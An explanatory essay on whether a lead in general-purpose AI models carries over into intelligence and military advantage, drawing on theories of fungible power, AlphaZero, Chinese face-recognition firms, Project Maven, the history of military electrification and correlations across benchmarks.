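# Whether general-purpose AI models make a lead in one field usable in others

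## What it means for a lead in AI to be transferable

Companies in the United States, China and a few other countries build AI models that write software, translate, summarise documents and answer questions, mainly for businesses and the public. Intelligence agencies and armed forces do similar work when they read foreign messages, look for flaws in other countries' computer networks and plan the movement of supplies. If a firm has the best coding assistant on the market, what does its country gain in spying or fighting?

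For most of the history of machine learning, developers trained each system for one job, and a system that sorted photographs could do nothing else. A developer's capability lead, meaning the margin by which its best models are ahead of a rival's in performance or in months, therefore stayed in the field where the developer had won it. Now one model can do many different tasks, so a developer that leads in one may also be ahead in the rest. Whether that lead is worth something to a government is a separate question.

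### From one job to many

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the change as two lessons. By 2016, researchers had learned that deep learning, which trains networks of simple computing units arranged in many layers, could master almost any task for which they could measure success, given enough data and computing power. They might measure success against a set of labelled photographs or by the score in a board game. The resulting systems performed very well, but only on narrow tasks. Over the next nine years, researchers learned the more surprising lesson that a great many problems people solve by thinking can be put into a form that suits the same method.

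That second period produced the general-purpose model, or foundation model, which a developer trains once on broad data and people then use for many different tasks. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, computer code and often images. After each batch of predictions, a procedure slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct predictions more likely. Predicting such mixed material well requires learning grammar, facts and programming conventions, so nobody has to choose the model's task in advance.

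Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples from one field, such as medical notes or radar reports, which shifts the model towards that field. It costs far less than the original training. Many users skip fine-tuning and put their instructions and documents into the request instead.

All these stages use compute, the computing power that trains or runs a model, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations, chips or electrical power. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models of early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much compute to train as the largest of 2010, and performance rose steadily over that period. Since autumn 2024, developers have also improved results by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, so compute now matters when a model is used as well as when it is trained. Chips are not tied to a subject, so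 a data centre that serves programmers could also serve intelligence agencies if it had the right security.

Governments have reason to hope that commercial progress in AI carries over to their own work. Private investment in AI in the United States passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's whole budget for research, development and testing in 2025 was about $140 billion. Pruet and colleagues infer that states will get access to strategically useful abilities from an effort about as large as their own defence research. They also think general models may change security more than specialised military ones, because general models can help with things every government does, such as science, planning and forecasting. They cite the marine chronometer, a clock developed for commercial navigation. It gave navies precise longitude, and European fleets could soon reach countries that had been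 out of reach.

Their modern example is hypothetical. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made as much progress as in a century at the old rate. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, and the value of these submarines as a deterrent depends on their being hard to find. A company that sells general models has an interest in this argument. The chronometer is evidence that such a transfer has happened, but not of how often it happens.

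### The argument over fungible power

Political scientists were debating whether resources useful in one area could be used in another long before language models existed. They call a resource fungible if its owner can easily use it for different things, and their standard example is money. The question became pressing when the United States, the richest and best-armed state in the world, lost the Vietnam War to a much weaker opponent. One explanation was that it had the means to win but used them badly. David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), instead compared the loser to a card player who "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". He thought resources give power only in a particular setting, which depends on who is trying to get whom to do what.

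Baldwin observed that the owner of an oil field can easily convert it into a factory, but a state that can deter a nuclear attack will struggle to convert that ability into leadership of the Third World. A resource can even become a burden in a different setting. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear weapons would be sure to lose. Baldwin expected money, time and information to be among the more fungible political resources, but he thought none came close to being as fungible as money is in a market.

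Robert Art's *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) argues that military force carries over to other areas to some degree. Part of his argument, which Kenneth Waltz shared, was that power becomes more fungible as a state gains more of it. Baldwin's later survey, *Power and International Relations*, rejects this on the grounds that a rich person can buy more than a poor person but does not have more fungible dollars. Art also argued, as Guzzini's *Power analysis* (2010) relates, that leaders sometimes form a rough sense of one another's strength, even though capabilities may be hard to measure cleanly. Guzzini accepts this but answers that such estimates work only while the states concerned agree on how to make them.

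A lead in AI is transferable if its holder won it in one field and can turn it into an advantage in another at low cost. Baldwin's point about the dollar is a useful warning here. A firm with ten times as many chips as its rivals may lead in ten fields because it paid for each of them separately, in which case its lead in coding hasn't helped it in the other nine. But general skill at reading, reasoning and programming looks much more like information, which Baldwin put near the top of his ranking, than like a warhead. His scepticism about power in general therefore doesn't settle whether a lead in AI is transferable, but it does mean that we can't assume the answer.

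### Four questions

A better score in a second field is not yet a strategic advantage, which is an improvement in what a state or firm can achieve against a rival's resistance. A lead can fail at several points on the way there, and it helps to ask about each one separately:

- Transfer: does the skill carry over?
- Adaptation: what does the change of use cost?
- Absorption: can the organisation use the result?
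- Exclusivity: can rivals get it too?

Only testing can show whether a lead in one field transfers to another. A model that is good at repairing software, for example, may or may not be good at breaking into it. The costs of adapting a model go well beyond fine-tuning, since an agency may also need secret data that the developer never saw, computers that meet the rules for classified material, and experts to check the output. If adapting the model costs nearly as much as a purpose-built system, the commercial lead has saved the agency very little.

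The national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often saw the ability to absorb AI as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut. The paper roughly estimates that the United States had more than five million AI chips in early 2026, enough to produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain. Output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power. The paper leaves open whether this was because the models were too weak or because their users were too slow. The two explanations have very different consequences for a country that is ahead.

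It also proposes measuring part of the problem by "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to turn computing to national purposes and the moment the capacity is running. Suppose American companies owned more chips than China did, but China could connect its chips to its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), in a week, while Washington needed a year. The larger American stock would help little in a short crisis.

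Exclusivity is the easiest of the four to overlook, because a firm can lose it and still top the rankings. Rivals can do their own research or rent the leading model. If a good enough open-weight model exists, they can download it; anyone can run and alter the trained parameters of such a model. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model on a better one's outputs to copy part of its ability. Governments try to slow all this with compute controls, which limit who may buy, rent or use advanced AI chips.

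In a hypothetical case, country A's leading firm has the world's best coding model, and A's intelligence service wants to get into country B's networks. B's software contains 100 undiscovered flaws. With older tools, A's analysts find 40 of them. B's defenders, searching independently, also find 40 and repair them. On average, B will have repaired 40 per cent of the flaws A found, which leaves A with 24 it can use (40 × 0.6).

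A's service now fine-tunes the coding model for $2 million, far less than the cost of pretraining one, and finds 60 flaws. The skill has carried over cheaply. While B's defenders find only 40, A has 36 usable flaws (60 × 0.6), up from 24. Then B's defenders rent the same model through a company in a third country and also find 60. This leaves A with 24 usable flaws (60 × 0.4), the number it started with, although its firm still leads every coding test.

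With other figures, the effects would not cancel exactly. If the model took both sides from 20 flaws to 40, A's usable stock would rise from 16 to 24 even though B also had the model. But B's spies could expect the same gain against A, so neither country would move ahead of the other. Delay matters more than the exact figures. If B needed a year to get the model, A could use its 36 flaws for that year, which might be long enough for its purposes.

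### Two expectations

People who write about AI and national power tend to start from one of two opposed expectations. One is that a small general lead becomes dominance everywhere. If one model does every kind of mental work and its skills improve together, whoever is first in one field will soon be first in the others, including the research that produces the next model. The leader would eventually gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals. Pruet and colleagues cite *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* as works that examine how even a small initial lead could have this result.

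On the other view, countries compete separately in chatbots, factory robots, surveillance, drones and codebreaking, rather than in a single AI race. Each contest has its own data, equipment and institutions, and winning one does little to help a country win another. This is close to Baldwin's view of power, which compares a country's resources to a hand of cards whose value depends on the game.

The OpenAI paper supports the idea that a lead in AI can cover many fields and still be small. It reports that the most advanced models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, and infers that if this continues, the group that first reaches one threshold will be first to reach many. It gives no measurements of this pattern. The paper also says that only a few countries produce such models, although many groups are not far behind.

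The value of a small lead in AI depends on whether the benefits come gradually or suddenly. Pruet and colleagues describe one case in which AI improves steadily as resources grow, so that a lead of a few months brings roughly a few months' benefit, and another in which ability jumps. Military planning shows how a jump could happen. Some moves look attractive at first but turn out badly after, say, eleven further steps. A planner who can reliably look only ten steps ahead will make such a move, and an opponent who can see twelve can lure them into it, so a small difference in foresight decides the outcome. The paper also describes an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary ability in a few narrow areas such as cybersecurity. A lead could then be very valuable in one field and almost worthless in another.

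The paper does not choose among these cases. It concedes that so much about future AI is unclear that experts hold incompatible views of how it will affect security. On science alone, it cites both Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that better predictions from wrong theories might slow research and the Microsoft chief executive's aim of fitting 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. Lasers and hypersonic missiles are also hard to predict, but, unlike with AI, few people argue over whether they will let small groups undermine states. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, said that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Nobody interviewed for the paper was confident that they could predict the result.

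## Go, face recognition and drone video: leads that stayed in one field

The case for treating general-purpose models as something new would be weak if leads in older AI systems had already spread easily from field to field. DeepMind's game-playing programs, Chinese face recognition and the Pentagon's first deep-learning system for drone video are a fair test of this, because all three worked well and their owners wanted to use them more widely.

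### Three games, three networks

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. It had learned at first from records of earlier games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind then generalised that program into AlphaZero, which could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses those numbers to select which lines of play to explore, and then picks a move. The program trains by playing itself, badly at first because its parameters are random. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the estimates better match the real results and the move probabilities better match the search's choices.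 The programmers need to supply only the rules of the game.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three games, except for the schedule for how fast the network learns and the amount of randomness in its exploration. But they trained a separate network for each game, starting each from random parameters. 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's own AI chips) generated the practice games, and 16 second-generation TPUs adjusted the network. The last column below is the 5,000 chips multiplied by the training time.

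| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Chip-hours of practice games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws | 45,000 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games | 60,000 |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games | 1,560,000 |

Training for Go took about 35 times as many chip-hours as training for chess, and none of the work on chess reduced that number. Reusing the chess network would have been awkward, since its input describes a chessboard and its output assigns probabilities to chess moves.

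The method moved to other games much more easily. Stockfish, the leading chess program, relied on rules and weights that strong players and programmers had tuned by hand, so turning it into a shogi program would have taken a great deal of work. DeepMind mostly had to remove the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. For example, a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero had used this to get eight training positions from every one it played. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward. AlphaZero did without it and still beat AlphaGo Zero at Go. In the textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), Aske Plaat credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-player could be both general and strong.

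Only the training method was general, though. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) conceded in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, that AI systems of the time often failed on "even slightly modified tasks". The method also needed a simulator that could run millions of games and score each one perfectly. To use it for a campaign at sea, a navy would have had to write rules as exact as those of chess, which nobody knows how to do.

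### From police cameras to shops

Chinese face-recognition firms come closer to having a lead they could use in another field. They sold software to the police, and the video they handled in that work helped them make products for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured this effect in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*.

The economists identified 7,837 face-recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Such a contract could give a firm access to a great deal of data. One police department in Heilongjiang Province, for example, ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The economists couldn't see exactly what data each firm received, so they used cameras as a proxy. They called a contract data-rich if the agency's prefecture, a unit of government below the province, had more high-resolution cameras per person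 than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer. The first police contract was data-rich for 387 firms and data-scarce for 532.

Chinese firms have to register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, which gave the economists a count of each firm's later products. A neural network sorted the products by their descriptions, classing a "visual recognition system for smart retail", for example, as commercial. Beraja and colleagues then measured how each firm's output changed after its first police contract, and compared that change between the data-rich and data-scarce groups. Any government contract may bring money and reputation, so comparing contract winners only with one another helps to isolate the effect of the data.

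After three years, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the comparison implied they would otherwise have, an increase of 20.2 per cent on their pre-contract level. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, an increase of 51.9 per cent, so the extra government work did not crowd out the commercial work.

The firms with data-rich contracts were older and had already released more software, which might have biased the result. But the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The effect also held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out firms whose first contract came from their home province. The product count is less precise, because it does not measure quality and the network that sorted products by intended customer matched human labels only 72 per cent of the time. The direction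 of the effect is therefore more certain than its exact size.

The skill that moved from state to commercial use was still face recognition. Police want to match faces across videos, and so does a shop that wants to follow its customers from aisle to aisle. Nothing in the study suggests that police video helped anyone improve translation software or missiles.

Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* presented research by Beraja and colleagues as a sign that authoritarian states may have an "inherent and decisive advantage" over democracies in face recognition. The research doesn't establish such an advantage even in that field, because they compared Chinese firms with other Chinese firms. They left the question of whether surveillance states have an advantage to later work.

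### Project Maven and the scrub brush

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring commercial deep learning to a war zone within the year. Its first product was a set of object detectors for drone video, though it later added language models. Advisers had told the department to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where occasional mistakes would not be disastrous, and drone video fitted that description well. A team of analysts working around the clock could use only a fraction of what one drone recorded, and much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet (Allen, 2017, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*).

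The first detectors had to recognise 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* (2017). American companies and universities already led the world in image recognition, but their success rested largely on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. By 2017 the best programs misidentified fewer than three per cent of its everyday objects. Trajectory Magazine's *Actionable Automation* pointed out that overhead images show objects from a different angle and that few of them were labelled.

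Maven's staff therefore had to make their own labels. People marked up more than 150,000 images one by one for the first training sets, and the team hoped to reach a million by the end of January 2018. It needed so many because the detectors had to cope with different altitudes, camera angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. The project cost about $70 million.

The team trained its detectors on thousands of hours of archived drone video from the Middle East. In December 2017 it tried them on live video from ScanEagle, a small drone, elsewhere in the region. A few days into the trial, the detectors identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017). Jack Shanahan, the general in charge, explained that the new location might have more scrub brush, fewer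 buildings, or animals that had not appeared in some of the old videos. The team revised the software six times in about eight days, and accuracy rose to around 80 per cent.

Eight days is quick, but the task and the part of the world stayed the same, and the team still needed engineers on hand and analysts to correct the software's mistakes. Some of the improvement may also have come from ordinary repairs to new software. Changing the sensor was a bigger job. Maven's managers wanted to move on to Gorgon Stare, a set of cameras on a larger drone that can film a whole town at once. Shanahan called the labelling, training and refinement this would take "the PhD-level problem that we have up next".

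The difficulty did not go away with experience. A Kyiv Independent article on Maven's later use in Ukraine cited Bloomberg figures showing that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, dropping to 30 per cent in snow. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven in 2023, has since asked companies to bid for $708 million of data labelling, as Poulson notes in *The next year of AI target analysis*. That is about ten times the price of the entire original project.

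### Why the skill did not travel

For each system, someone had to define a right answer in advance, either by labelling examples or by writing a reward function, which is a rule for scoring results. Both methods tie the network to a particular task. A detector with 38 outputs has no output for a thirty-ninth kind of object, and a reward for winning at Go does not train a network to play chess.

A network's design could narrow its use further. AlphaGo Zero's network detected the same patterns at every point on the board, which suits Go because its rules are the same everywhere. Engineers building image detectors could save computing and some examples by starting from a network already trained on everyday photographs, because its early layers detect edges and textures that also appear in other pictures. But that network had not learned what a pickup truck looks like from above, so people still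 had to label trucks.

### Was China the new Saudi Arabia?

If every task needed its own examples, the country with the most data might still lead in the most tasks, as many people concluded. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology investor, wrote that data was the new oil and that "China is the new Saudi Arabia". *The United States Can Only Achieve AI Dominance with Its Allies* (Ryseff, 2020) described a belief among Chinese AI experts that a large population and lax privacy rules gave their country a durable advantage.

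*Messier than Oil* (2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disputed this argument. A country's total stock of raw data reveals little about its advantage, because an army trains a system only on data for one application, after people have digitised, cleaned and labelled them. The advantage in that application goes to whichever country gets its data ready first, and a country with less raw data may well be quicker.

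CSET also judged that China's access to commercial data was unlikely to give it an edge in military operations, because military systems need data from the environment they will operate in. The Batch's *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the analysis, gives the example of a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes, which would get no help from civilian traffic data. Maven's trial supports this point. American drone video from one part of the Middle East was an imperfect guide to another part, so video of shoppers in Shenzhen would have been a very poor one. CSET added that newer techniques might reduce the need for large real-world datasets, though it was unsure how well they would suit military work.

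Believers in a data advantage were right that police video helped Chinese firms make more face-recognition software, but it helped because the data matched the product. They wrongly assumed that a country could use any data for any project. CSET's doubts covered commercial models as well as commercial data, but its judgement about models was based on the narrow ones of 2020. It can't settle what happens with a model trained on a broad mixture of text and code.

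### What governments and firms could reuse

Maven would have taken far longer without commercial technology. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led the team, called commercial computer vision "stunning" and credited it to university researchers and the $36 billion that industry had invested in the previous year. That is roughly 500 times Maven's cost. Google gave the project access to TensorFlow, its software for building neural networks, which DroneDJ noted was open source.

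People and chips could also be moved to other work. None of Maven's six founding members was an AI expert, and most of the top talent in AI worked outside the usual defence contractors, so the team began by looking for partners in industry and universities. It won the support of some of the field's leading specialists. The Pentagon had spent billions of dollars on cloud computing, but none of it suited the training of neural networks, so the team had to build its own clusters of graphics chips, which other military projects could then use. Police work helped the Chinese face-recognition firms in a similar way. After data-rich contracts, they released more software for storing and moving large datasets, which is useful well beyond face recognition.

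How the team worked mattered as much as its equipment. Allen thought Maven succeeded because a small team showed early versions to working analysts and changed its plans when they complained, whereas a normal defence programme passed a project from one office to the next for years. He expected many imitators and worried that they would copy the technology but not this way of working.

Rivals could reuse the same methods, which limited the lead they gave. DeepMind published pseudocode for AlphaZero, and much of the research behind Maven was free online. Allen contrasted this with stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, on which the United States had held a near-monopoly for almost four decades. Maven's labelled drone footage was much easier to keep from China, but it had little use beyond finding objects in drone footage.

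## How electricity changed armed forces

The Go and drone-video systems each had one use, so we can learn little from them about a technology with thousands. Electricity is a closer comparison. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning group, popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity". In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe pursued the comparison by studying how electricity affected armies and navies. They concluded that it helped most in countries that already had a strong civilian electrical industry, and that the benefits took decades to appear.

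### Three features, three predictions

Economists and historians mostly agree on what makes something a general-purpose technology:

- Engineers can go on improving it for a very long time.
- Many industries use it, and for many different purposes. A screw fails this test, because almost every industry uses screws but only to fasten things together.
- Its full benefits depend on changes in other technologies. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor.

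Ding and Dafoe applied this to armed forces by treating branches and units as economists treat industries. They predicted that the military effects would be broad, coming more from many small uses than from one great weapon. They also expected the effects to appear slowly, because people have to learn new skills and reorganise their work. Some effects would be indirect, because a country with more productive factories can make more arms.

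They predict that a general-purpose technology will favour militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology, which they call the "industrial dependency hypothesis". Civilians have far more uses for the technology than soldiers do, so civilian firms have most of the engineers and money and make most of the improvements. By contrast, a country can maintain nuclear weapons without a large nuclear power industry.

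### Searchlights, radios and factories

The main electrical inventions came within about twenty years. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) dates the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current, to 1866, though the first version of the paper gave 1871. The steam turbine generator followed in 1884 and the transformer, which changes voltage, in 1886. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888.

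Armed forces used electricity for searchlights, gunnery and communications rather than for the superweapons many people at the time expected. One publication of 1896 predicted rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun thought an electrical machine that could kill whole armies would bring peace. In practice, the French used searchlights to spot the Prussians besieging Paris in the war of 1870–71. Warships began to fire their guns electrically, which let one officer fire them all at once. The dreadnought, the new battleship of the early twentieth century, relied on electrical range-finding and communications to hit distant targets with its heavy guns. During the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines, and British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, which helped bring the United States into the war.

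Even experts misjudged which uses would matter. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 electrical and mechanical devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

The indirect effect is harder to measure. Electric motors supplied just under 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. They made mass production easier, and in the Second World War American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined. But the United States also had more people, money and raw materials, so the aircraft total doesn't show how much electricity contributed. Ding and Dafoe note that one study of five industrial countries cast doubt on whether electrification raised productivity much, though later research based on patents found a general increase.

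To test for delay, they recorded when armed forces first had each application and when its use became widespread. The table also includes submarines as a comparison.

| Application | First in service | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Royal Navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of British naval guns | Early 1870s | About half the battle fleet by 1914 |
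| Electrically powered machine guns in the US Army | 1950s | 1960s |
| Submarines | 1900 (US Navy) | 1913 (leading navies) |

Radio took 14 years to spread through the Royal Navy, and submarines took 13 to spread through the leading navies, so a single use of electricity did not necessarily catch on slowly. The whole process took so long because new uses kept appearing, and some of the most important, such as radar, did not arrive until the 1940s. The machine guns are weaker evidence of delay, because an army that adopted them in the Vietnam War may have had no earlier need for them.

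Some of the delay came from concerns about authority. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw that it would let people on land give orders to captains at sea. American coastal forts had a different problem because they had standardised on direct current while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate systems cost too much, so the army eventually had to switch.

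### Britain, Russia and the submarine

The Russian military tried hard to master electricity. It paid for research and foreign travel, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1877 Japan sent a delegation to learn from its mine school. In 1904 Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat.

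Ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, Germany captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. One of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills and equipment to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans could learn the Russians' marching orders. A former US Army signals chief and a military historian blamed the defeat largely on "an almost total lack of signal communication".

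Britain began the First World War with one of the best military communication systems, and Ding and Dafoe attribute much of its advantage over Russia to civilian industry. Russia took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. It had no leading electrical company and bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad. When the war cut off these imports, Russian factories couldn't replace them. British signals intelligence could recruit from a large pool of civilian electrical engineers. Even in countries with many skilled electrical workers, the armed forces had to compete with civilian employers for them. Before the war, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100.

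Russia was also much poorer than Britain, and its officers may have been more conservative. Either could explain the gap, even if the electrical industry played no special role. To check, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which arrived in the same period and also changed naval warfare but had few other uses. If poverty or conservatism explained the gap, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines.

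Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the First World War, and in 1912 it launched the *Krab*, the world's first submarine minelayer. British submarines sank 15 merchant vessels in the Baltic, and Russia's Bars-class boats sank eight there in 1916–17. Russian submarines sank or captured another 25 ships in the Black Sea.

This comparison is clever but has weaknesses. The Russian army failed at Tannenberg, while the submarines belonged to the navy, so a difference between the two services might explain part of the result. Sinkings also depend on how many enemy ships there are to attack. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge in a note that Russia had relied on Germany for diesel-electric engines, so its weak electrical industry held back its submarines too. That fits their theory but makes submarines a poorer control. They accept that one case can't establish a general rule. Russia's experience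 makes it likely that a civilian base matters, but it doesn't show how much.

### The case for levelling

Other scholars expect commercial technologies to narrow the gaps between militaries. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of railways, which let nineteenth-century armies move and concentrate troops much faster. Merchants wanted railways too, so many countries soon built dense networks and no army could keep an advantage in them for long. He thought the same might happen with AI if military algorithms stayed close to civilian ones. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, likewise argued that "general purpose tech has a greater leveling effect than prestige tech". By prestige tech he meant projects like space exploration that have high fixed costs and depend on governments.

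Horowitz did not treat levelling as certain. The leaders could keep their advantage if the most important military uses turned out to have no civilian equivalent, or if computing cost too much for most countries. He also knew that countries with access to a technology still have to work out how to use it. Every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 and used carrier planes mainly to spot targets for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields.

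Much of the disagreement is therefore about what it means to have a technology. Horowitz argues that railways were not exclusive, because rivals could build them too. Ding and Dafoe focus on how well a military absorbs a technology, and in their view an army that has bought one dynamo has not electrified. Both can be right if a technology reaches every country quickly but only some can use it well. Under the industrial dependency hypothesis, the strongest military stays ahead only if it is also better connected to a strong civilian industry than its challengers are.

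### From armies to whole economies

In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding makes a similar argument about economic leadership. He thinks a country takes the lead by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely through its economy than its rivals do, even if someone else invented it. He is arguing against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. A government that agrees with Ding will train large numbers of ordinary engineers, whereas leading-sector theory would lead it to fund elite laboratories and try to stop secrets leaking.

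The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review, calls the historical cases the most persuasive part of Ding's book. In Britain's industrial revolution, productivity did not rise sharply until decades after the famous textile inventions, which fits Ding's emphasis on the slow spread of machinery and mechanical skill. Germany later led in chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by making interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan excelled at consumer electronics and semiconductors. Leading-sector theory implied that it would overtake the United States, but it never did. Ding argues that this was because American businesses adopted computers more widely, helped by universities that trained many more software engineers.

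Ding told Schneider, in *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that he concentrates on economic power because it is "the most fungible aspect of power". A rich country can pay for armed forces, and its success may also win admirers abroad. Baldwin similarly sees money as one of the more fungible resources, though he would add that whether wealth helps depends on the contest. If Ding is right, the best commercial AI could matter to a country's military even if no soldier used it, because it would make the country richer. But the benefit would come slowly, and it would go to the country that used AI most widely, which need not be the one with the best model.

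Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book tries to explain only how technology contributed to Britain's rise, if technology was the driving force. The reviewers in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025) still found several gaps.

Drezner complained that the theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Ding replied that researchers can make a reasonable attempt at predicting this, for example by counting how many classes of patent use a technology's vocabulary. Drezner also found almost no politics in the book, although new technology creates losers who may try to block it. Ding agreed that this needs more work.

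Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raised what may be the more serious objection. They wanted Ding to specify which institutions are good at spreading technology before he looked at which countries succeeded. Otherwise a country's success becomes the evidence that its institutions were good, and no case could disprove the theory. Ding conceded that he had not specified the institutions precisely, and that they had changed over time from evening lectures for mechanics to computer science degrees. The comparison of Britain and Russia is less open to this objection, because electricity production per person is a measure of industry that doesn't depend on who won a battle.

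David Kang's simpler explanation was that Japan had too few people to match the American economy. Ding answered that he was comparing productivity as well as size, and that in the early 1990s Japan's economy had reached 71 per cent of America's. Population doesn't explain why Japanese productivity stalled. Computers may not fully explain it either, since Ding acknowledged to Schneider that fiscal and monetary policy played a part.

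### Can software spread faster?

Ding and Dafoe thought most writers on military AI expected results too soon. If AI followed electricity's timetable, counted from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

That date is the weakest part of the analogy. Most people couldn't use electricity until power stations and cables were built, while a new AI model runs on computers and networks that already exist. Horowitz pointed out that a drone flown by an algorithm could look exactly like one flown by a distant pilot, because only the software would differ. A model that writes code can also do some of the work of connecting itself to older systems, whereas people had to redesign factories to suit electric motors. When Schneider's co-host, Teddy Collins, raised the ease of copying software, Ding conceded that his multi-decade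 predictions might be "a bit outdated in a software-based world". He still thought the historical record deserved more weight than it was getting, and cited a 2018 Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 3 per cent of firms used machine learning. That survey predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how fast general-purpose models spread.

Copying a technology is only one step in adopting it, though. The US Navy took a long time to adopt radio largely because officers were defending their authority, and getting the sets sooner would not have changed their minds. Armed forces still have to retrain staff, get purchases approved and buy sensors or vehicles that work with the new software, all of which can take years. They may move faster when their country's leaders feel threatened. *Technological Change and the International System*, a study of two centuries of technology adoption, found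 that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated in a few states, apparently because their leaders worry more about attack or coercion.

Differences in these delays could easily outweigh a small lead in models. Suppose country A has a new model six months before country B, but A's armed forces need five years to put it to use and B's need three. B's forces will be using it a year and a half before A's.

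## Whether models that lead in one field lead in the others

A six-month lead helps a country only in the fields where its models are ahead. The OpenAI paper gave no measurements to support its claim that the best models improve in several fields at once, but other researchers have tested this using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. They mostly find that a model that does well on one benchmark does well on others too. The reason is harder to establish, and it affects whether we should expect the pattern to extend to intelligence work or war.

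### One number from many tests

Suppose four models take three tests and get these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| B | 24 | 44 | 52 | 40 |
| C | 56 | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| D | 88 | 68 | 84 | 80 |

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models. With these figures the weights are equal, so the first principal component ranks the models by their average score, which is the hidden "general ability" number.

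The squared differences between each score and its test's mean, which is 50 for all three tests, add up to 7,280. If each model scored its own average on every test, so that A got 20 on all three and D got 80, the total would be 6,000. The first component therefore explains 6,000 ÷ 7,280, or 82 per cent, of the variance. The second component, which captures as much of the remaining variance as possible, is the gap between mathematics and coding. It explains another 11 per cent.

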